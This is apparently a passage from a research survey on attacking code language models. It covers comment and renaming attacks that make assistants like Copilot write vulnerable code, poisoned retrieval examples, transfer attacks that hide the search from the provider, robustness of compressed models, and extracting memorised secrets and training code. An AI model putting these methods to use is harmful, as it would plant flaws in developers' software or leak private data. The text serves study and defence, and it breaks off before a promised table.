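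Jenko and colleagues tested INSEC on 16 weaknesses in five programming languages, with four test tasks for each weakness and 100 completions per task, and used CodeQL to judge the results. Vulnerable completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 22% to 73%, with almost no loss of working code. GitHub Copilot, tested in June 2024, was about as easy to attack. Some open models lost up to 22% of their correct completions, which a user might notice, but larger versions of StarCoder2 lost less than smaller ones. Finding a comment for one weakness cost at most $5.80 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

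A plug-in that can alter Copilot's requests can also run commands on the developer's machine, so the attacker already has easier ways to do damage. INSEC's advantage is that the developer accepts the flawed code as their own and ships it to customers.

### A name in someone else's file

Coding assistants also add code from other files to the prompt, so that their suggestions fit the project. In the XOXO attack, a malicious contributor renames an identifier in a shared file. The program behaves as before, so the change looks harmless in review. When a colleague's assistant later adds that file to its prompt, the new name causes it to write worse code.

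Štorek and colleagues demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot in a web application built with Django, a Python framework. Copilot first suggested a search function that used Django's protection against SQL injection. After the researchers renamed a variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`, Copilot suggested code that put the visitor's text straight into the database query. GitHub has since fixed this case.

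For a larger test, they gave eight models programming problems along with three unrelated solved problems, and renamed identifiers in that surrounding code. GCGS guided the search by the model's average confidence per token:

$$\text{confidence}(x) = \frac{\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the code that the model writes. Dividing by $n$ keeps long answers from looking less confident than short ones. Claude's interface does not reveal probabilities, so for Claude the researchers tried single renamings without guidance.

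The table shows ASRs for five of the models, counting only problems that each model solved before the attack. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the attack succeeds if the new code fails any unit test. On the Python part of CWEval, it succeeds if the new code still works but fails a security test.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
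| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% |

The security results come from very few tasks. All the models' starting scores on CWEval are multiples of 4%, which suggests there were 25 tasks. Claude's 40% would then be four tasks out of ten, and GPT 4.1's 50% would be six out of twelve. These attacks also took more than 4,000 queries per task on average.

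Guidance added only 8.8 points at most to the ASR on the unit-test problems. Most of the success comes from trying many names on models that are sensitive to irrelevant details. Some of it may be luck, because Anthropic's interface can return different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, so repeated queries could produce a failure even if the renaming had no effect. This matters more at temperature 1, where the ASR on CWEval for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B reached 82.5% after an average of 1,456 queries. Sending the unchanged prompt the same number of times would show how many of those failures the new names caused.

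In one example from Štorek and colleagues, renaming `results` to `adapter_mode` in a function that writes temporary files changed how GPT 4.1 wrote a separate function for checking web redirects. The original version accepted `example.com` and its subdomains. The new version accepted any address ending in those letters, including `attackerswebsiteexample.com`. The flaw is a missing dot in a comparison, so nothing in the code looks malicious. The renaming looks less natural, because `adapter_mode` is an odd name for text to be written to a file. Štorek and colleagues measured naturalness by how much of the code stayed the same, which does not capture whether a name fits its use.

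A contributor with permission to change the project could also write vulnerable code directly. A renaming is harder to trace to its author, but the attacker must predict which files the assistant will read and rebuild the victim's prompt closely enough for the same name to work on both.

### Poisoned examples in a code library

In retrieval-augmented code generation, an assistant searches a library of code for examples similar to the user's request and adds the best matches to the prompt. Teams often build these libraries from public repositories and datasets, sometimes to give the model secure code to imitate. An attacker can publish a poisoned example in one of those sources. The example takes effect as soon as the library includes it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

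Earlier attacks of this kind filled the library with existing vulnerable code or with documentation recommending the attacker's own software package. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) instead builds an example for a task and a weakness that the attacker chooses. It starts from a safe function that performs the task, breaks its protection, and adds a comment claiming that the code is secure.

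One of their examples is a Java function that downloads a log file. The safe version passes the visitor's file name through `securityCheck`, which keeps it inside the log folder. The poisoned version instead calls `filename.trim()`, which only removes spaces from the ends. The function still downloads log files, but a visitor can now reach files outside the folder. The comment added for this weakness reads "All file paths are validated and normalized".

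The attacker knows nothing about the victim's library, search system, model or defences, and may plant only one example per task. Gadey and colleagues made 85 poisoned examples, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten weaknesses. They added these to a library of 12,053 functions taken from real security fixes, so the poisoned examples made up 0.7% of the total. The search system turned each request and each example into a vector, found the closest matches, re-ranked them with a second model, and put the top three in the prompt.

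The researchers then sent one request per poisoned task to three open models at temperature 0. An attack succeeded if the poisoned example reached the prompt and another language model, GLM-5.1, judged that the generated code contained the chosen weakness. The last column gives the results with CodeGuarder, a defence that looks up security advice relevant to the request and adds it to the prompt.

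| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

Without the defence, all 85 poisoned examples reached the prompt. Command injection, code injection and server-side request forgery (making the server send requests on the attacker's behalf) succeeded every time on all three models. Unsafe deserialization succeeded in only five of ten cases on each model.

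Some of these flaws would have appeared without the poison. When the researchers replaced it with safe versions of the same functions, Code Llama still produced the target weakness for 25 of the 85 requests, so the poison accounts for roughly 54 of the attack's 79 successes. The attack still succeeded 77 times without the reassuring comments and 78 times with reworded requests, so neither change made much difference.

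The generated code also resembled the poisoned examples. On CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two programs from 0 to 1, Qwen's output averaged 0.594 when compared with those examples and 0.169 when compared with the safe originals.

The measured ASR depends on which model judges the outputs. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same Qwen outputs, the ASR was 100% without CodeGuarder and 61% with it, both about 20 points higher than when GLM-5.1 was the judge. The perfect retrieval rate is also a best case, because every request described a task that a poisoned example had been built for. Of 50 requests that the attacker had not anticipated, eight brought a poisoned example into the prompt, and six of those eight produced vulnerable code.

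### Preparing the attack on another model

In a transfer attack, an attacker searches for a misleading input on a small open model and then uses it on a larger one. Jenko and colleagues tried this with INSEC. Comments found on StarCoder-3B raised the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct completions that were vulnerable from 22% to 55%, and comments found on CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59%. Searching on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself raised it to 73%, so comments found on the small models produced about two thirds of that increase without querying the target during the search.

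Transfer did not save money here, because renting a graphics card to run the search on an open model would cost an estimated $6 to $12, slightly more than querying GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct directly. But a direct search sends the provider millions of tokens of nearly identical requests, which it could notice and block. The provider cannot see a search run on the attacker's own machine, and its query limits do not apply there.

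An attacker can also query one model to reduce the number of queries needed to attack another. GCGS has an optional warm-up stage that learns, from about 1,100 functions, which new names tend to lower a classifier's confidence. On Devign, this cut the average number of queries from 259 to 167 for CodeBERT and from 177 to 46 for CodeT5+, and raised the ASR to 97% or more. The warm-up for CodeT5+ took about 1.7 million queries to a stand-in model. It saved 131 queries per function, so an attacker would have to attack almost 13,000 functions to save as many queries as the warm-up used. The warm-up therefore makes sense only because queries to the attacker's own model are cheap and private.

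An attacker can prepare the CodePoisonRAG examples without any queries, and the same 85 examples worked on all three models. But none of those three models has more than 16 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct is much less capable than the models developers use in late 2026. It is unclear how well these inputs transfer to current large models.

### Defences and what they cost

The standard defence for a classifier is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Yang and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on ALERT's examples by 87.6% for CodeBERT and 92.3% for GraphCodeBERT. Štorek and colleagues generated one adversarial example for each function in Devign's training set, retrained three classifiers, and ran GCGS again, but found almost no benefit.

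| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 87.4% | 177 | 444 |

CodeT5+ became somewhat harder to attack, and the other two apparently became easier. The two papers probably disagree because they test different things. A model can learn to handle the kinds of names that ALERT produces and still fail on new ones found by a stronger search. Half of the retraining data was also altered programs, so a team that tries this defence should check that accuracy on ordinary code has not fallen.

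Normalising names before the model reads the code would stop renaming attacks completely. If a tool replaces every local variable with `var1`, `var2` and so on, renaming `buffer` to `queue` no longer changes the model's input. Attackers can change the code's structure instead, and the survey by Chen and colleagues mentions AdVulCode, an attack that works on models with this kind of name mapping. Normalisation also discards information. Du and colleagues easily ruined summaries by changing function and parameter names, which shows how heavily models rely on those names, so normalisation would probably harm a summarizer more than a vulnerability classifier.

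For generators, Jenko and colleagues tested a similar step, removing all comments from the prompt. This eliminates INSEC's comment, but the models then produced only 89.6% as many correct completions on HumanEval, a loss similar to the one the attack causes. Removing only non-English characters would reduce correctness less, but it does not stop the attack. When the researchers limited INSEC's search to ordinary characters, vulnerable completions still rose from 17% to 73%.

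The researchers also tested a filter that rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. With a strict threshold, the filter caught over 89% of attacked prompts but blocked so many ordinary ones that correct completions fell to less than 30% of their usual number. It caught no attacks when the threshold was loose enough to let every ordinary prompt through.

A defender can also put instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to undo suspicious changes is unlikely to help against a good renaming, because `queue` is a normal name and nothing in the code shows which name it replaced. General security advice helps a little. Adding "This code should be secure" above INSEC's comment lowered the share of vulnerable completions from 76% to 62%, still far above the 22% without an attack. An attacker who knew about the instruction could repeat the search for a comment with the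 instruction in place.

CodeGuarder's more specific advice worked better. It halved the success of CodePoisonRAG on Qwen, but was much less effective on the two models specialised for code. It also raised the average number of tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236 and the response time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

Scanning the finished code avoids these drawbacks for the model, and CodeQL would catch the flaws that Jenko and colleagues counted, since they used it to find them. It is less likely to catch flaws like the one in the redirect check, where the code is missing a condition. For attacks through shared files, Štorek and colleagues suggest that assistants record where each piece of context came from, so that a team can trace a bad suggestion to the change that caused it. None of the seven major assistants they surveyed let developers view, limit or log the code it added to the prompt.

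## Whether compressed models are easier to mislead

Researchers tested most of the input attacks above on full-size models, but developers' editors often use compressed ones. Compression can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged while making its answers easier to flip by renaming a variable. Distilled classifiers show this weakness most clearly. The evidence for quantized models is mixed, and the differences are much smaller.

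### Three compression methods under the same attacks

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned CodeBERT, the decoder-only CodeGPT and the encoder-decoder PLBART for clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarization, all in Java, and then compressed them. They ran four renaming attacks (ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random) on 4,000 test examples per task. As in earlier tests of these attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) counts only examples that the model got right before the attack, and an attack on code summarization succeeds only if it reduces the summary's BLEU score to zero.

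For pruning and quantization, the researchers tried several settings and chose a version that lost no more than 5% of the original model's performance. This limit let them prune 40% to 45% of CodeBERT's weights. All the compressed classifiers stayed within about three points of the original accuracy. For summaries, the 5% limit must mean five BLEU points, because quantized CodeBERT fell from 18.8 to 14.8, a loss of about a fifth. The researchers distilled only CodeBERT, and only for the two classification tasks, because their distillation tool, Compressor, does not handle summaries.

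In the table, a compressed model counts as more robust if its ASR was lower than the original's. The last column shows CodeBERT's results under ALERT.

| Compression | Comparisons | Compressed model more robust | ASR on clone detection, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 36 | 12% | 16.8% |
| Quantization | 36 | 22% | 9.7% |
| Distillation | 8 | 0% | 97.1% |

If compression made no difference, the compressed model should win about half the time. The low win rates support the paper's conclusion that compression usually weakens a model, but they don't show by how much. Quantized CodeBERT's ASR was 9.7%, so quantization could have added no more than 9.7 points in that test, even if the original model had resisted every attack. The 36 comparisons are also not fully independent, since they come from nine compressed models, each attacked in four ways.

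The distilled model did far worse. It classified 96% of the pairs correctly before the attack, so an ASR of 97.1% leaves about 3% correct afterwards. This student may have been especially fragile because the researchers kept CodeBERT's full vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which Compressor normally shrinks. If the student also had to fit into the usual 3 MB at 32 bits per weight, it could use at most about 15 numbers to represent each token, compared with CodeBERT's 768. A model with such crude representations might easily confuse one name with another.

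Quantized CodeBERT resisted attacks better than pruned CodeBERT on one classification task, clone detection, but worse on the other, vulnerability detection.

### What similar accuracy can hide

Awal and colleagues later compared students directly with their teachers, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, when they introduced MetaCompress, a testing framework for distilled models. The students came from Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH, a newer method that aims for robustness. Eleven of the twelve students scored within three points of their teacher's accuracy on clone detection or on Devign, a set of C functions used for vulnerability detection.

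The researchers attacked the AVATAR and MORPH students, which were usually less robust than their teachers. According to the abstract, the students' performance drop was "up to 285% greater" than the teachers'. This percentage is relative to the teacher's drop, so if the teacher lost 10 points, a student with a 285% greater drop would lose 38.5. The gap was widest for CodeBERT on clone detection. It was fairly small for GraphCodeBERT and for vulnerability detection, and in a few clone detection tests the student was more robust than the teacher. Results were similar for CODA, an attack that also changes a program's structure.

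Accuracy can miss such differences because two models can be right equally often on different programs. When there are only two labels and the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $x$ be the share of programs that only the teacher gets right, and $y$ the share that only the student gets right. Then

$$x + y = \text{disagreement}, \qquad x - y = \text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{student's accuracy}$$

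On Devign, students disagreed with their teachers on 29% to 36% of functions. If a student disagreed with its teacher on 36% of the 2,732 test functions and was two points less accurate, it would get about 520 functions (19%) wrong that the teacher got right, and about 460 (17%) right that the teacher got wrong. Their accuracy scores would show only the difference, about 55 functions. Two classifiers with accuracies of 61% and 59% and unrelated errors would disagree on about 48% of functions, so these students resemble their teachers less than their accuracy suggests.

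MetaCompress checks for such differences by running the student and its teacher on the same unaltered programs. It tests four relations that should hold if the student behaves like the teacher. The table shows how often students violated the first three relations and how far they deviated from the fourth.

| What should match | Test | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Both models give the same answer | 3–7% broken | 29–36% broken |
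| Probabilities | The two distributions differ by no more than 0.5 | 3–13% broken | Up to 31% broken |
| High confidence | Where the teacher is at least 90% confident, the student gives the same answer with at least 90% confidence | 3–4% broken | 43–62% broken |
| Calibration | Both models are equally accurate within each band of teacher confidence | 0.2–6.3 points apart | 1.6–14.3 points apart |

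The probability test uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution $P_S$ is from the teacher's distribution $P_T$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{y} P_T(y) \log \frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

If the teacher gives "vulnerable" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 51%, the models agree on the label but fail the probability test, with a divergence of 0.62.

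*MoEKD* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2026) includes an example of how a student model's lower confidence can help an attacker. Teacher and student both classify a function as vulnerable, with probabilities of 99% and 51%. An attack then renames `off` to `addr` and `sig` to `tag`. The teacher's probability falls to 79% and the student's to 41%, so only the student's classification changes. The student's probability fell by 10 points and the teacher's by 20, but the student's started just above the 50% threshold.

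The paper's headline figure of 62% behavioural discrepancy comes from the high-confidence test of AVATAR's GraphCodeBERT student on Devign. It is a percentage of the functions on which the teacher was at least 90% confident, and it includes cases where the student gave the same answer with less confidence, so it is not the student's error rate. CodeBERT has no result for this test because it was never that confident on Devign.

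MetaCompress finds real differences between students and their teachers, but its scores predict resistance to attack poorly. Students broke the relations most often on vulnerability detection, where the gap in robustness was fairly small. CodeBERT's students behaved much like their teacher on clone detection, where the gap was largest. Lower confidence can't explain this large gap, because those students were nearly always as confident as the teacher. They may have relied more heavily on names, which a comparison on unaltered programs would not reveal. Awal and colleagues suggest that a student with fewer than 10% violations may be stable enough for a non-critical task such as clone detection, but that advice applies only where nobody has a reason to attack the model.

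The problem also occurs outside code. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* that distilled and pruned language models performed about as well as the originals on familiar kinds of text but were significantly less robust on unfamiliar ones.

### Distillation that aims for robustness

MORPH makes robustness one of the goals of distillation. Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, measures robustness by counting prediction flips:

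$$\text{flips}(M) = \big|\{\, t : M(t) \neq M(t') \,\}\big|$$

Here $t$ is a test program and $t'$ is a copy in which GPT-3.5 has renamed functions and their parameters by using synonyms or spelling out abbreviations. For example, it changed the function name `qemu_spice_display_init_common` to `initialize_spice_display_common` and the parameter `ssd` to `display`. Each program has only one renamed copy, so the test is more like ordinary variation in how programmers name things than an attacker's search through many possible names.

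On 4,000 clone detection examples, CodeBERT changed its answer 32 times (0.8%) and its published AVATAR student 172 times (4.3%), which Panichella reports as a 440% increase. On the 2,732 Devign functions, the increase was smaller, from 406 changed answers to 449, but the full-size CodeBERT already changed its answer on about 15% of functions.

MORPH trains a varied sample of small student models and records the accuracy and flips of each. It uses these results to fit two regression models that predict both scores from a student's design. A genetic algorithm then searches for designs that balance accuracy, flips, file size and computation. The search takes about 3.5 seconds with the regression models, compared with an estimated 750 hours if every candidate had to be trained.

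Finally, MORPH trains the chosen student on both original and renamed code, using the teacher's answer to the original program as the target for the renamed one. The student therefore learns to ignore the renaming even where the teacher would have changed its answer.

The table shows the number of flips for full-size models and for students of 3 MB and 6 MB. The student figures for AVATAR and the smaller MORPH models are medians over repeated runs. "Retuned" means the full-size model's fine-tuning data included renamed code.

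| Model and task | Full size | Full size, retuned | AVATAR, 3 MB | MORPH, 3 MB | MORPH, 6 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 32 | 29 | 129.5 | 34.5 | 20 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 406 | 245 | 444 | 326 | 275 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 45 | 40 | 123 | 53 | 24 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 399 | 214 | 423 | 284 | 191 |

At 3 MB, MORPH's students had 47% fewer flips than AVATAR's on average. They were also six to seven percentage points more accurate on clone detection and about equally accurate on vulnerability detection. Part of the accuracy gain arises because AVATAR did worse in this experiment than in its own paper, with its CodeBERT student reaching 89.6% on clone detection instead of 93.7%. Doubling the file size to 6 MB helped considerably, and these larger students had fewer flips than the retuned full-size models in three of the four cases.

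Much of MORPH's benefit on vulnerability detection came from its training data. When Panichella left renamed code out of the training, CodeBERT's prediction flips rose from 326 to 405 and GraphCodeBERT's from 284 to 385, which removed most of MORPH's advantage over AVATAR. The same change added only 11.5 flips for CodeBERT and 7.5 for GraphCodeBERT on clone detection, where most of the improvement seems to have come from the search for a suitable design.

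A low flip count can also be misleading, because a useless model that classified every function as safe would never flip. The formula also counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a flip. The count therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy, and no 3 MB student exceeded 60% accuracy on Devign.

Awal and colleagues tested the published students with three stronger attacks, ALERT, MHM and WIR-Random. On vulnerability detection, MORPH's GraphCodeBERT student was less robust than AVATAR's under all three, even though MORPH had cut flips by a third in this setting. MORPH trains a student against one plausible renaming per program, whereas these attacks keep trying names until one works. A student's resistance to an average renaming is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the worst one.

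*PIONEER* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by including an adversarial attack in distillation. According to Awal and colleagues, it uses examples generated by ALERT to judge how robust a student model is. They report an 87.54% gain in robustness and a 1.67% drop in accuracy across CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, but do not give the gain's baseline. If the final test also used ALERT, the result would show resistance only to the attack that guided the student's design, and other attacks might still succeed.

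MoEKD takes another approach and changes the teacher. Its name stands for "mixture of experts knowledge distillation". The method starts from BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions labelled with 88 types of weakness, and sorts the types into ten groups. It trains one expert model to recognise each group, and a router to predict which experts are most relevant to a given function. The two most relevant experts then produce a joint answer:

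$$\ell = w_1 \ell_1 + w_2 \ell_2, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{p_1 + p_2}$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the experts' raw scores, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the router assigns to the experts. If $p_1$ is 0.6 and $p_2$ is 0.2, the experts' weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The student learns to reproduce the joint scores. The experts and the router are needed only during training, so the finished student is no larger than an ordinary one.

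Awal and colleagues compared MoEKD with distillation from a single teacher, using the student designs from Compressor and AVATAR. Each cell of the table gives the single-teacher number first and the MoEKD number second.

| Teacher and student design | Accuracy | ASR, ALERT | ASR, MHM | ASR, WIR-Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Compressor | 54% → 61% | 62% → 51% | 76% → 68% | 72% → 65% |
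| CodeBERT, AVATAR | 57% → 63% | 66% → 58% | 81% → 73% | 76% → 67% |
| GraphCodeBERT, Compressor | 59% → 62% | 61% → 55% | 75% → 70% | 72% → 64% |
| GraphCodeBERT, AVATAR | 58% → 62% | 78% → 50% | 89% → 62% | 83% → 55% |

MoEKD improved both accuracy and robustness in every case. The reported robustness gain of up to 35.8% is the relative fall in attack success rate from 78% to 50%, or 28 points, in the pairing where the single-teacher student was weakest. In the other three pairings, the relative falls range from about 7% to 18%.

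Even the best of these students is easy to attack. On GraphCodeBERT with the AVATAR design, a student with 58% accuracy and an ASR of 78% classifies about 13% of all test functions correctly after ALERT. With MoEKD, that share rises to 31%. Half the functions in the test set are vulnerable, so random guessing would classify about 50% correctly.

The comparison doesn't show why several experts help. The experts learn from labels for the type of weakness, which the single teacher does not receive, and MoEKD trains eleven large models instead of one. Testing a single teacher trained on the same labels, or a group of ordinary teachers, would help separate these effects. Awal and colleagues also left out MORPH and PIONEER because they wanted to measure the experts' effect without any training aimed at robustness. The results therefore don't show which of the three methods produces the most robust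 student.

### Quantized code generators

Evidence that quantization does little harm to robustness comes mainly from studies of code generators. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Smaller = Weaker?* that Wei and colleagues (2023) changed prompts in three ways and found that 8-bit generators were about as robust as the originals.

Fang and colleagues tested twelve open models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGen and StarCoder2 families. They altered the English part of programming problems by capitalising up to five random letters, replacing some words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. In one problem, the translation changed "a given number of lists" to "a specified number of lists". The full-precision DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B then misread the task, while the quantized version gave the same correct answer as before.

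They compare the number of points that each version loses on pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt:

$$\text{RRS} = \frac{\text{points lost by the original model}}{\text{points lost by the quantized model}}$$

A relative robustness score (RRS) above 1 means that the quantized model lost less performance than the original. If rewording lowers the original model's performance by six points and the quantized model's by four, the RRS is 1.5.

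The quantized model was more robust in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with 7 ties. The paper's conclusion gives the first percentage as 59.72%, which contradicts both the abstract and the detailed results. If each of the 119 comparisons that were not ties were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The comparisons also overlap, because MBPP and its extended version test the same problems. These results are not good evidence that quantization makes a generator more robust, but they also show no general loss of robustness.

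Individual scores can look extreme because the RRS is a ratio of small numbers. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's score of 5.0 after the round trip through German could mean that the original model solved five fewer problems and the quantized version one fewer.

The effect of quantization on robustness may depend on model size. Fang and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally became more robust after quantization, while those above 7 billion tended to be more robust at full precision. Llama 3.1 8B followed this pattern on MBPP, but StarCoder2 15B gave mixed results. The larger models are closer to those programmers use now, so the average over all twelve models may be too favourable to quantization.

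The paper also reports that quantized models were usually more robust to random noise added to their weights. That comparison may be unfair because the researchers added noise only to "gradient-related parameters", and PyTorch, the software they used, does not compute gradients for integer weights. The noise may therefore have missed most of the quantized matrices while affecting the whole original model. In any case, someone who controls only the prompt can't add noise to the weights.

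The type of test may help explain why the findings on generators and classifiers differ. Fang and colleagues made random changes to each prompt without looking at the model's response. The attacks in Awal and colleagues' comparison tried many names and succeeded if any one worked. A slightly less stable model might handle one random change as well as a more stable one, but fail more often when an attacker can keep trying. The generator results therefore suggest that quantization is safe when users word their requests differently, but they are much weaker evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

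### From small classifiers to large generators

The most alarming results come from models compressed far more than anyone compresses a large generator. Compressor and AVATAR shrink CodeBERT by a factor of about 160, while quantizing a 16-bit generator to 8 or 4 bits makes it two to four times smaller and keeps every layer. Quantizing a 125-million-parameter classifier also did much less damage than distillation, so the compression method probably matters at least as much as the size of the original model.

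The lack of evidence on distilled generators is a more important gap. The distillation method SODA produced a generator with 6.7 billion parameters, which at 16 bits per weight is more than four thousand times the size of a 3 MB classifier. Awal and colleagues left SODA out of their attack experiments because its published materials were incomplete. A student that large has far more capacity to copy its teacher's behaviour, so results for 3 MB classifiers can't show how much of the teacher's robustness it would keep.

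The tests on generators also didn't measure what most attackers want, which is working code that contains a vulnerability. Fang and colleagues counted programs that stopped working, and a developer's own tests would catch many of those. The short comments that Jenko and colleagues found with INSEC would make a more relevant test. A researcher could search for a comment on the full-precision model, try it on the quantized copy, and then repeat the search on the copy itself. The comment found on the full-precision model would probably often work on the copy, since such comments already transfer between different models.

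Full-size models are also easy to mislead, so compression may not be the main concern. The GCGS search by Štorek and colleagues flipped 93% of uncompressed CodeBERT's correct answers on Devign. A team that returns to the full-size model would avoid the weakness that distillation adds but would still need other defences.

These experiments do not test whether parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) makes models easier to mislead. The classifiers were fine-tuned using each model's standard procedure, and Fang and colleagues used released generators without further tuning. They cite studies of QLoRA on code generation and summarization, but for its memory savings and output quality, not its robustness. Because PEFT leaves the pre-trained weights in place, it might preserve what the model learned from seeing many names for the same thing, but it might equally preserve the reliance on names that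 renaming attacks exploit.

For a fair test, a researcher would tune two copies of one base model on the same data, one with LoRA and the other by updating all its parameters. The researcher would then attack only programs that both copies classify correctly, and allow the same number of queries against each copy. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy or in the attacker's effort could look like a difference in robustness.

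## Extracting training data and copying code models

Some attacks extract information from a code model rather than change its behavior. An attacker may get the model to reproduce pieces of its training code, including passwords and licensed source, or can use its answers to train a copy.

### Getting training code back out

When a passage appears in many training files, as licence notices do, a model can learn to continue it word for word. For example, *Towards Safe, Secure, and Usable LLMs4Code* (Al-Kaswan, 2024) reports that Codex could solve problems from the practice site HackerRank without the full task description. When researchers altered the problems slightly, Codex tended to repeat the original answers.

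An attacker looking for secrets writes a prompt that might precede one in a real file, such as `secret_key = "`, and samples many completions. Most will be invented. The attacker ranks them by how confidently the model predicts them, but dull text such as a row of zeros is also easy to predict. A common score corrects for this:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity}(x))}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

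Perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well, and $\text{zlib}(x)$ is the text's size after ordinary file compression. Suppose a 40-character key has a perplexity of 1.5 and compresses to 48 bytes, while a string of 40 zeros has a perplexity of 1.2 and compresses to 11 bytes. The key scores 0.008 and the zeros 0.017. A lower score suggests memorization, so the key ranks higher. The attacker then checks the top candidates, for example by searching for them in public code.

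An attacker who has part of a file can prompt the model with it to try to recover the rest. Researchers usually measure memorisation this way because they can compare the output with the real continuation. An early study, *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), found that code models memorised less than natural-language models, and that larger models memorised more.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, an open code generator with public training data. They took 1,000 passages from Java files, all with more than three duplicates in the training data, and counted how often the model's most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. With 250 tokens of prompt, the 15-billion-parameter version reproduced 54.9% of the passages and the 3-billion-parameter version 48.3%. These rates do not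 apply to the training data as a whole, because the sample included only duplicated passages.

The amount of text that could be extracted depended more on the type of content than on model size. With 100-token prompts, the largest model reproduced 81% of data passages, such as dictionaries, and 76% of licence notices, but only 35% of ordinary program logic. The extracted text included names, email addresses and GitHub links.

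### The same logic in different code

A model can also leak a function from its training data without repeating the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) describes one such function, which had hard-coded values for particular cities. Given the function's signature and the code before it, the open model OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with the same logic but a different structure.

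To find such cases, an AI coding agent ran the original function $x$ and the model's version $x^\star$ on about ten inputs and compared everything they did, including return values, errors and file changes:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\text{inputs on which } x \text{ and } x^\star \text{ behave identically}}{\text{all inputs tried}}$$

Meeus and colleagues count a function as functionally memorised if the match rate is at least 80%, the wording differs, and a version of the model without the same exposure to the data fails the test. The last condition helps separate memorisation from ordinary programming skill.

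The tests covered up to 5,000 functions from each dataset, all containing logic that an owner might want to protect. OLMo-3-32B had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of them, while two older models, StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B, had memorised 0.3% to 0.5%. Some of these cases may reflect general improvement rather than memorisation, since the later version of each model had also trained on other code. Comparing text missed 92.2% of the OLMo-3-32B outputs that behaved like the original, so a filter that blocks only near-copies would let most of them through.

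Running each function took two to five minutes. A language model judge was a faster substitute, and it caught 68% of the matching functions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. But only about 2% of the functions matched, so about 42% of the functions it flagged would be false positives.

### Was this file in the training set?

Membership inference asks whether a model trained on a given file. A code owner can use it to look for unlicensed use, and an attacker can use it to learn that a confidential project was in the data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the file, which tends to be lower for files it has seen. Boilerplate has a low loss in any model, so a better test subtracts the loss of a reference model trained on other data:

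$$f(x) = L(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If a file has a loss of 0.8 in the suspect model and 1.4 in the reference model, the difference of −0.6 suggests that the suspect model was trained on the file.

*How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?* (Haque, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried four such tests on 1,000 code samples from a public training set and 1,000 from outside it. On full-precision Pythia models, the reported AUCs range from about 64% to 68%. An AUC of 68% means that the test rates a random training sample as more likely to be training data than a random outside sample about two times in three. That is weak evidence about any single file, both for an owner trying to prove a licence violation and for an attacker.

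### What fine-tuning adds and hides

Fine-tuning data may be more sensitive than pre-training data because it often includes a company's private code. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files for three epochs, then tried to extract passages using 100-token prompts. The table gives the share of passages that each model reproduced exactly. The figures in brackets are percentage-point increases over the model before fine-tuning, which could already complete some passages.

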